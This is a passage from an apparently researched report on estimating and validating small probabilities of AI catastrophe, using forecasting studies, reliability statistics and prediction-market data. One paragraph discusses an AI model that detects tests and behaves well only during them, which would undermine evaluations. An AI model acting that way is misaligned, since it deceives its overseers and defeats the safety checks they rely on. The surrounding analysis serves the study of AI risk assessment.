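All of this suggests that people give small probabilities too much weight, but they often give them too little when they learn about a risk from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read a description of the gamble, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had to learn about it by sampling its outcomes on a computer. Most of the second group sampled just a few times, so many rarely or never saw the large loss.

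People who work on AI have seen successive model generations arrive without a catastrophe. If each generation carried an independent 1% risk, ten generations would still pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, so a clean record is weak evidence against a risk of that size. It may still feel like strong evidence to someone who has lived through it.

According to Morris, people usually ignore a very unlikely event or treat its probability as zero, but greatly overestimate that probability when asked to think about it. She calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physicist associated with the idea that measuring something disturbs it. An adviser might therefore put the probability of catastrophe too low if they never think about it, and too high if they have just spent a day writing about it.

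### Splitting an event into named parts

Listing the ways something could happen tends to raise the total probability people give it. Tversky and Koehler (1994) explained this in *Support Theory*, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind. They asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave it 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%.

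When students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes of death separately, their total estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53%. The true shares were about 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural ones. Splitting therefore improved the estimate for the common event but worsened the estimate for the rare one, which was already four times too high.

A form that asks separately about engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, rogue AI systems and "anything else" will probably get a higher total than one that asks about AI catastrophe as a whole. The higher total is not necessarily wrong, because the list may remind an adviser of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. But the board shouldn't compare one adviser's total with another's single answer.

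The effect can also go the other way. In some experiments, people who learned the probability of each pathway to an outcome judged the outcome less likely, perhaps because each number was small. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed those experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers. An adviser who estimates the probability of each pathway may arrive at a high total, while a board member who only reads the list of small percentages may think the total is low.

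### Forms that leave no room below 1%

Some answer scales make it impossible to tell the board's two advisers apart. Randle and Eckersley (2015) surveyed the public in four Western countries about threats to humanity. The lowest option on their scale was 1 in 100, labelled "no chance, almost no chance", so both advisers would have had to choose it.

A form that asks for percentages is more flexible, but many people will still round to whole numbers, which turns anything below 0.5% into zero. Questions whose answers must add up to 100 probably encourage this. In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, anyone who wanted to give catastrophe 0.1% had to take a tenth of a point away from another level of harm, which makes it tempting to write 0 or 1 instead.

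Zero is a much stronger answer than most people who write it can mean. Evidence multiplies odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so no safety test result could change the mind of an adviser who believed it. Rounding up also distorts the estimate, because someone who believes 0.1% but writes 1%, as the smallest whole percentage above zero, has given the other adviser's answer.

### Better ways to ask

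A logarithmic scale leaves enough space to tell small probabilities apart. On a line with equally spaced marks at 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on down to 1 in a million, 0.1% and 1% are a full step apart. There is some evidence that finer distinctions improve forecasts in general. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) found that 888,328 geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when rounded to coarser categories, such as those that US intelligence analysts use. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) also list response scales with more distinctions among the ways to improve forecasts.

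Neither work shows that a logarithmic layout makes estimates below 1% more accurate. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on forecasting methods comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. The ends of the scale may also anchor estimates. The midpoint of a logarithmic line from certainty to 1 in a million is 1 in 1,000, so an adviser who marks the middle for lack of a better idea will appear to believe the chance is 0.1%.

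Comparison with known risks has a little more support. Karger demonstrated it by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. Karger added that nobody knew whether this works on average.

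In experiments, people who saw comparison risks made fewer gross overestimates of rare events, but their answers were no more consistent with ratings on other kinds of scale than the answers of people who saw no comparisons. The graduates' survey also shows that a list of very rare events can pull answers down to the bottom of the list. A list for the board should therefore include plenty of events on both sides of the range that matters, such as dying in a car accident, which has a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100 in the United States.

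People can also compare events in pairs, judging which is more likely and by how much. *Eliciting subjective probabilities through pair-wise comparisons* (Por and Budescu, 2017) turned such ratios into probabilities by taking geometric means. Suppose an adviser thinks the catastrophe is twice as likely as a 1-in-1,000 event and a tenth as likely as a 1-in-100 event. These answers imply probabilities of 0.2% and 0.1%, whose geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.14%.

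Por and Budescu tested their method on combinations of everyday events, such as a sunny day together with a rise in the stock market, and on made-up events whose frequencies the participants had learned. In both studies, probabilities calculated from the ratios were significantly more accurate than those people gave when asked directly. This is the best evidence that any of these remedies improves accuracy, though sunny days and market gains are not rare. The method also exposes inconsistency, because an adviser with perfectly coherent ratios would have reached the same figure by both routes.

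Answers in the form "1 in N" avoid decimals and can be as small as the respondent likes, but they are easy to misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think 1 in 700 is the larger risk because its denominator is larger. For probabilities below 1%, it advises using expected frequencies with the same denominator. The two advisers' estimates would then be 1 in 1,000 and 10 in 1,000. This makes the numbers easier for readers to understand, but doesn't necessarily make the advisers' estimates more accurate.

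Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, suggested asking in steps. The adviser would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow the estimate within that range. He offered no test of the idea. In 2024 Karger mentioned an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking about low probabilities produced more accurate forecasts than others. The experiment had forecasts from only a few hundred people at the time, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up.

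The remaining remedy is to ask the same question in two formats. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, had people estimate how deadly various illnesses are, some as a death rate and others as, for example, the number who survive for each one who dies. An illness could look more than ten times as deadly in one format as in another, but people ranked the illnesses in much the same order whichever format they used. This suggests that a board could put some trust in experts' judgment of which of two models is more dangerous, but less in their judgment of whether a model's risk is below 0.5%.

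Asking someone the same question twice and averaging the answers can improve accuracy a little. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people general-knowledge questions with percentages as answers, then asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger when the second guess came three weeks later. They did not study very small probabilities, and they used the same format both times.

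A second question is mainly useful to the board for checking whether an adviser has a stable belief. If an adviser writes 0.8% on one form and 1 in 2,000 on another a few weeks later, with no news in between, the answers differ by a factor of 16 and fall on opposite sides of the 0.5% limit. The board would do better to ask the adviser why they differ than to average them.

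## How many outcomes it takes to separate 0.1% from 1%

An adviser can give the same answer on every form, weeks apart, and still be wrong. The usual way to check is to compare the adviser's probabilities with what happens. A simple calculation shows that telling a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk this way takes hundreds of outcomes.

### The rule of three

If each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of a bad event, the chance that none occurs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 1%, the chance of no bad events in 299 trials is just under 5%. After 299 trials without a bad event, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%, meaning that a *p* of 1% or higher would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

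If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is close to 3/*n* for small probabilities. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients. It takes about 300 trials without the event to support "below 1%", 600 to support the board's limit of "below 0.5%", and 3,000 to support "below 0.1%".

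Ten uneventful model generations are too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, gives an upper bound of 26%. This is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well; it is not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations, and recommends being "candid" instead, by using everything one knows. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that multiplying several such bounds together makes the result even more pessimistic.

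### What a run of safe generations shows

The board has a narrower question than the surgeons, because it only wants to know which of two advisers is right. One safe generation barely favours either, but the evidence builds up. After *k* of them, it favours the adviser at 0.1% by a factor of

(0.999 / 0.99)<sup>*k*</sup>

Ten generations in a row without a catastrophe are 1.095 times as likely if the risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%. A board that started with even odds between the two advisers would now think it 52% likely that the lower figure is right. Evidence of 20 to 1, which would move even odds to about 95%, would take 332 safe generations in a row, or 166 years at one generation every six months. A single catastrophe would cancel the evidence from about 254 safe generations.

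### Scoring the advisers on other questions

The board could instead test its advisers on many other rare events. Suppose there are questions whose true chance is always 0.1%, and one adviser answers 0.1% each time while the other answers 1%. The log score gives each of them the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. When nothing happens, the adviser at 0.1% gains a little on the other, and when an event occurs, that adviser loses a lot. The average gain per question is

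0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) = 0.00674

The difference between two advisers' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so evidence of 20 to 1 means a lead of ln 20, or about 3.0. If the true chance is 0.1%, the adviser who says 0.1% needs about 445 questions to build that lead. If the true chance is 1%, the adviser who says 1% gains 0.01407 per question on average and needs about 213. Both figures assume that the questions are independent.

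These are averages, and luck makes a big difference. If the true chance is 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that none of the 445 events happens, which gives evidence of 56 to 1 for the right adviser. There is a 29% chance that exactly one happens, which cuts the evidence to 5.6 to 1. In the remaining 7% of cases, two or more happen and the evidence favors the wrong adviser. A board that wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong adviser, whichever one is right, needs about 630 questions. It would then choose the adviser who said 0.1% if no more than two of the events happen.

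As in the earlier example with 20,000 events, the Brier score barely changes between answers of 0.1% and 1%. Answering *q* when the true chance is *p* worsens the score by (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> on average. Mistaking 0.1% for 1% therefore worsens it by about 0.00008 per question, while mistaking 40% for 50% worsens it by 0.01, over 120 times as much. With the log score, the two mistakes worsen the score by 0.0067 and 0.020, only a threefold difference.

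Switching to the log score gives forecasters more reason to separate such small risks, but it does not reduce the number of outcomes the board needs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) similarly argues that rescoring or aggregating safety test results cannot add information that the tests did not collect.

### The same problem in software

Engineers faced this difficulty decades ago, with much smaller probabilities. Aviation rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that someone who has watched a program run for *t* hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give only even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failure. Reaching even odds for a billion hours would therefore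 take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way does not help enough, because the remaining bugs show up more and more rarely. The exception is a system that rarely acts but that engineers can test quickly. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14-million-year test would take 16 days.

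The board's limit is millions of times looser than one in a billion, but its trials are much scarcer because each model generation takes months. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this kind of case. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its projects, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten generations without a catastrophe would leave a 1-in-12 (8.3%) chance of one in the next. Lowering that chance to 1% would take 98 such generations, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 998. We do know other things about AI models, so 8.3% is not a sensible estimate. Still, the formula shows that an adviser who says 0.1% must be relying almost entirely on something other than the track record.

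In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to being read as setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about whether the tests themselves could be trusted.

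AI developers can also run many tests, but a test prompt is a different kind of trial from a model generation. According to Kaur, 299 prompts with no harmful answer are enough to reject a harm rate of 1% per prompt, so existing test suites work well for common harms but not for rare ones. If a model's harm rate was below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 such prompts would not provide 2-to-1 evidence that the rate has halved. A model with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would still give 10,000 harmful answers over a billion prompts.

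### Adding prior confidence

Researchers in software reliability have since developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what engineers already believe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. The conservative version requires only a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *ε*", where *ε* is the engineers' goal. It then uses the prior that leaves the least confidence in the system, out of all those that fit the statement.

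For a record without failures, the worst case places all the confidence *θ* exactly at *ε*, and all the doubt just above the limit *p*. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the rate is below *p* is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

A standard analysis requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues found that an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

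The same formula works for the board if *ε* is 0.1% and *p* is 1%:

| Prior confidence that the risk is at most 0.1% | Confidence that it is below 1% after ten safe generations | Safe generations needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 569 |
| 50% | 52.3% | 326 |
| 90% | 90.8% | 83 |

Ten safe generations hardly change any row. The method reduces the amount of testing needed by someone who already has good reasons to be confident, and it prevents them from adding further assumptions unnoticed, but it cannot supply those reasons. Zhao and colleagues also point out that no amount of failure-free testing can support a bound below *ε* if the assessor has no other prior knowledge.

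A car's designers might get their prior confidence from a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately. Strong prior confidence is harder to justify for frontier AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and they needed 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in all seven together. They expected this to be very hard, although an argument with several independent lines of support might do better.

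### Generations are neither independent nor alike

All these calculations assume independent trials with a constant risk. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who is unsure whether the trials are independent. To this assessor, a long record without failures could mean that the software is reliable or that outcomes tend to repeat, perhaps because all the tests were easy. In the worst case, the second explanation becomes more likely relative to the first as the record grows, so further successes eventually lower confidence in the software. A few isolated failures are evidence that outcomes don't simply repeat, so a record that includes them can support more confidence than a perfect one.

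An AI model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them would also produce a perfect record. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits how much we can learn from all the tests together. More tests of the same kind would then help little.

Successive generations also differ, and even a modest change can make most of an old record useless. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Although their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth only about 120 clean summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less than the one before.

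Replacing the software is a bigger change than a new season. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the company is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles without a fatality. If it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the company has no separate grounds for confidence in the new version. For machine learning, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes reusing data from earlier versions as probably infeasible, because nobody can explain well enough what the models do.

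Companies build each new AI generation to be more capable, so the two advisers might dispute the assumption that it is no worse than the last one. Suppose they agree that each generation is 1.7 times as dangerous as the one before, and differ only on whether the next one carries a 0.1% or a 1% risk of catastrophe. The risk then shrinks so quickly going back through earlier generations that their record without a catastrophe, however long, favours the lower estimate by only about 1.013 to 1.

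### No score after extinction

Scoring has a further problem if the catastrophe is human extinction, because nobody would be left to grade the forecasts. Any record that people can score will show no extinction, so a forecast of 0.1% will always score better than 1%, and a forecast of zero will score better than both, whatever the true risk was. The log score normally deters people from forecasting zero because the penalty for being wrong is infinite, but nobody could apply that penalty after extinction.

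A catastrophe that kills just over 10% of humanity would leave plenty of people to score the forecasts, but few advisers would care about their scores by then. The board could instead ask its advisers to predict what a panel of experts will say about the risk in five years, similar to how the tournament on extinction rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. This produces a score without waiting for a catastrophe, but the score measures agreement with later opinion, so an adviser who makes the same mistake as the panel will still score well.

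### Near misses and smaller harms

Serious incidents that stop short of catastrophe are more frequent, and they could provide evidence much sooner. Suppose every catastrophe starts with a serious incident, and there is at most one per generation. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(serious incident) × P(catastrophe, given a serious incident)

If both advisers believe that one serious incident in 50 would grow into a catastrophe, the adviser who estimates 1% must expect a serious incident in half of all generations, and the adviser who estimates 0.1% must expect one in every 20 generations. Ten generations without a serious incident would favour the lower estimate by (0.95/0.5)<sup>10</sup>, or about 613 to 1. If only catastrophes were counted, ten generations without one would favour it by 1.095 to 1. Serious incidents in three of ten generations would favour the higher estimate by about 11 to 1.

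Counting incidents only works if the advisers are right that one incident in 50 escalates. If both expect incidents in half of all generations, but one thinks that 1 in 50 escalates and the other 1 in 500, the count cannot settle their disagreement. The share that escalates also has to stay the same for new models. It would rise if a more capable model caused fewer small incidents but was harder to stop once something went wrong.

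*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much tests of individual steps can show about an AI agent's chance of completing a dangerous task. The agent must pass several milestones to complete the task, and testers start it just before each one to see whether it gets past. If it fails all ten tests at each of four milestones, those 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, provided every failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same tests support that 1% limit for only ten attempts.

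The result depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which their tests do not check. It requires that the agent never be more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. A low average pass rate is not enough, because passes can be correlated. Suppose that in 10% of runs an agent passes every milestone, and in the rest it fails every one. It has a 10% chance of passing each of two milestones, but its chance of passing both is also 10%, instead of the 1% that independence would imply.

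The type of incident also matters. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers take over from self-driving cars, though they consider it useful for planning. One possible reason is that take-overs can become rarer because drivers grow less watchful. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a failure log that doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

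Some tests also give the board far more information than others. Kaur's example is a test that brings out harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Failing to find harm in a single run of that test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A test that finds harm in 90% of both kinds doesn't help distinguish them, despite its high success rate.

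Before training starts, the board can ask each adviser how often they expect particular kinds of incident and what share of those would escalate. If the advisers disagree about how often incidents happen, a few generations of careful records may show who is closer. The records will look the same whoever is right about escalation, so the board will have to judge the advisers' reasons for those estimates.

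## What forecasting records show about unlikely events

The board cannot wait for hundreds of model generations to learn whether people can tell small probabilities apart, but it can check the millions of predictions that forecasters and traders have already made about other things. These records contain plenty of forecasts near 10%, fewer near 1%, and almost no scored forecasts at 0.1%.

### Markets, where prices stop at one cent

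The largest collection of low probabilities comes from prediction markets. Traders on Kalshi, an American exchange, buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies a forecast of roughly 5%. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. About a third of them, 106,209, were between 1 and 10 cents, the lowest range the study counts separately. Kalshi does not allow prices below 1 cent.

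Buyers of Kalshi contracts priced below 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Before fees, a buyer breaks even if events priced at 5 cents happen 5% of the time, so this loss means that long shots won only about 40% as often as their prices implied. Fees explain little of the loss, since Kalshi charged less than 7% of the price before rounding. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias, and it is one of the oldest findings about betting.

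Becker (2026), in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, found a smaller bias in 72.1 million Kalshi trades. Contracts at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time. Buyers of "yes" at 1 cent lost 41% of their stake on average, so those events happened about 0.6% of the time. Bürgi and colleagues took at most one price a day for each contract and left out markets that reset every hour, while Becker used individual trades. In both studies, the average error was well below a factor of ten.

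This is probably the best evidence that people can give roughly accurate probabilities near 1%. But Kalshi's traders had advantages the board's advisers lack. All the prices Bürgi and colleagues studied came from the last ten days before a market closed, and many of the contracts were on things like tomorrow's high temperature in a city, where traders get an answer every day. Kalshi's prices also can't be used to distinguish between the two advisers' estimates, because contracts on events with a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance can both cost 1 cent.

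A price may also differ from traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues mention a model by the economist Charles Manski, in which traders stake all their wealth on the contract they prefer. In that model, if the price is *p*, the average belief could be anywhere between *p*<sup>2</sup> and 2*p* − *p*<sup>2</sup>. At a price of 1 cent, the range is 0.01% to 1.99%, which includes both advisers' estimates. Under other assumptions about how much traders stake, the price equals their average belief.

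On Polymarket, a larger exchange, even the direction of the bias depends on how the results are weighted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes about 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, but 6.3 cents when every contract counted equally. They gained 4.1 cents when related contracts, such as those on each candidate in one election, were grouped and each group counted equally.

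Groups with many contracts dominated the average over contracts, and they tended to have worse returns on long shots. A few groups that attracted a lot of money dominated the average over dollars, and they also did badly. The 95% confidence interval for the 19.3-cent loss includes zero despite the very large number of trades, because the precision of the estimate depends more on the number of separate events than on the number of bets on them.

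The bias also varied by subject. Bets on long shots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but made money in sports. The study groups all prices below 10 cents together, so it gives no separate results below 5% or 1%. Neither exchange provides a standard factor that a board could use to correct an adviser's 1% estimate for long-shot bias.

### How much rounding destroys

The tournaments that produced the superforecasters recorded individual forecasts rather than prices. In the rounding study mentioned earlier, Friedman and colleagues replaced each of these forecasts, from 1,832 people on 380 questions, with the midpoint of a broader category. If the distinctions people made within a category were only noise, this rounding would not reduce accuracy and might even improve it.

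One of their scales had seven equal categories. The lowest ran from 0 to 14%, so forecasts of 1% and 12% both became about 7%. The table shows how much this changed the scores for forecasts in that category.

| Score | Superforecasters | All forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, mean change | 85.8% worse | 3.4% worse |
| Brier score, median change | 32.2% worse | 0.5% better |
| Log score, mean change | 70.4% worse | 1.1% better |
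| Log score, median change | 55.0% worse | 7.5% better |

Rounding the superforecasters' low probabilities removed information, although the mean change in their log score was not statistically significant. Results for forecasters as a whole were mixed. Under the log score, their low forecasts did better when rounded to 7%, so their most extreme forecasts were evidently too extreme.

Part of the 85.8% comes from how Brier scores are calculated. If an event doesn't happen, a 1% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0001 and a 7% forecast has a score of 0.0049. The second score is 49 times as bad, but both are tiny.

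Results for another of the scales, used by US intelligence agencies, suggest how far down the superforecasters' skill went. Its lowest category ends at 5%. Rounding to this scale worsened the superforecasters' Brier scores by only 6.1% on average, compared with 40.4% for the seven equal categories, even though some of its middle categories are wider. Most of the information lost by rounding to seven categories therefore seems to have been in the difference between forecasts below 5% and forecasts of around 10%. Merging all forecasts below 5% did little harm to the scores, but the Brier score would hardly reflect a difference between 0.1% and 1% anyway.

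About 19% of the forecasts in the record were exactly 0% or 100%, and about 12% were at most 5% or at least 95% and came within two weeks of a question's closing date. Friedman and colleagues do not report separate results for forecasts below 5% or below 1%. They changed every 0% forecast to 1% to avoid infinite penalties in the log score, so a forecaster who wrote 0 and meant one in a million got the same score as one who wrote 1%.

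The people who wrote the questions also aimed for events with a 10% to 90% chance, not rare ones, according to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers in *False Dichotomy Alert*. Many of the very low forecasts were probably about events that had once looked quite possible but had little time left to happen. Recognizing that a government is unlikely to fall in the next three days is a different skill from judging a danger that has never occurred.

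Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal categories each person could divide the probability scale into before finer divisions stopped improving their forecasts. The average superforecaster could use about 11, each roughly nine percentage points wide. People who had received an hour of training in probability could use more categories than those who had not, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. A board could give its advisers an hour of similar training, though nobody has shown that it helps with probabilities below 1%.

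### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Events that are rare in any one year are easier to study over longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances that borders would move or regions would secede. In 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

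The surveys left out countries such as Iceland, which nobody suspected of wanting a bomb. For five of the 42 questions about nuclear weapons, or 12%, the event happened within 25 years. That is about 0.5% a year for each country, the same as the board's limit for a model generation. However, the five cases involved only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because two of them appeared in both surveys.

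Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than non-specialists. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to countries that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists had no advantage: they gave an average of 37% to changes that happened and 14% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 41% and 14%. The specialist groups were small, with 15 proliferation specialists across the two surveys and nine border specialists.

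Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues suggest that scientists understand how to build a nuclear bomb much better than they understand what causes borders to change. Forecasting an AI catastrophe involves both kinds of problem. Engineers can measure much of what a model can do, but whether that leads to mass deaths also depends on attackers, governments and other models, and nobody has a tested theory of how these interact. The proliferation result shows that expertise can help forecast slow, unusual events, but it is weak evidence that expertise helps forecast an AI catastrophe.

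Forecasts on the two subjects were also biased in opposite directions. Over five years, forecasters overestimated the chance of nuclear proliferation by an average of two percentage points, when the true rate was 2%. They underestimated the chance of border changes by three points, when the true rate was 10%. Lowering all the forecasts to correct for a supposed tendency to exaggerate rare events would have made the border forecasts worse.

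None of this tests forecasts near 1%. The answer form went from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps, and the organizers told participants to write zero for any probability below 5%. Some participants complained. About 65% of the roughly 6,500 answers were zero, and no other answer was below 5%. The researchers again changed the zeros to 1% when calculating log scores. The specialists showed that they could tell "almost no chance" from "a real possibility", but the board needs a much finer distinction.

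The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Proliferation specialists gave an average of 5%, and the others gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists got better scores. But that outcome is only 1.09 times as likely if the true chance was 5% as it is if the true chance was 13%. If an attack had happened, the specialists would have scored worse than the others. On questions like this, a good score may show only that the forecaster gave a low probability to an event that didn't happen.

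The same study also checked whether forecasters' estimates for different periods were consistent, which can be done without waiting for outcomes. If a country has a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. Proliferation specialists came closest to the figures implied by constant risk, and their forecasts were also more accurate. An adviser whose estimates for one AI generation and for ten are inconsistent fails a check that the more accurate forecasters mostly passed.

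### AI progress that forecasters thought unlikely

The tournament on human extinction included short-run questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes by 2025. Four of those 38 were about AI performance. Three covered tests of language models, and the fourth covered the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

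| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Only one of the eight estimates was below 5%, and none was below 1%. Experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the errors on all four may come from the same mistake about how fast language models would improve, in which case the evidence favours the experts by closer to 3 to 1.

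The olympiad result may exaggerate the forecasters' error. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) simulated a perfect forecaster who predicted when 100,000 events would happen. Even these forecasts looked too low when they were scored before all the deadlines had passed, because events that happened early already counted while many later ones were still open. A question about the year of the first AI gold medal can have this bias, since only success could settle it early. Questions about a test score on a fixed date don't have this problem, and forecasters underestimated those scores too.

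Someone who is wrong about AI progress is not necessarily wrong about its dangers. Across all the questions with known outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

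The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and its experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1.

### A risk estimate that depended on a date

Mistakes about AI progress can directly affect an estimate of danger. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That threshold is about 1/8,000 of the death toll in the board's catastrophe. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%.

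The researchers then asked how the estimate would change if language models reached certain capabilities by early 2026. When the experts assumed that models would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, their median estimate rose to 1.5%. The generalists' answers were similar.

Most participants in the survey did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study. Models could probably also perform strongly on long questions about creating biological threats by then.

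An expert who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the capability arrives can think it at most 20% likely to arrive, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Once it had arrived, the same expert's figures implied an estimate five times as high. Medians do not combine exactly like one person's answers, but the experts might still have judged the danger of each kind of model correctly and been wrong by a factor of five about 2028, because they misjudged when the models would come. The board's advisers can make the same mistake about the model they are assessing.

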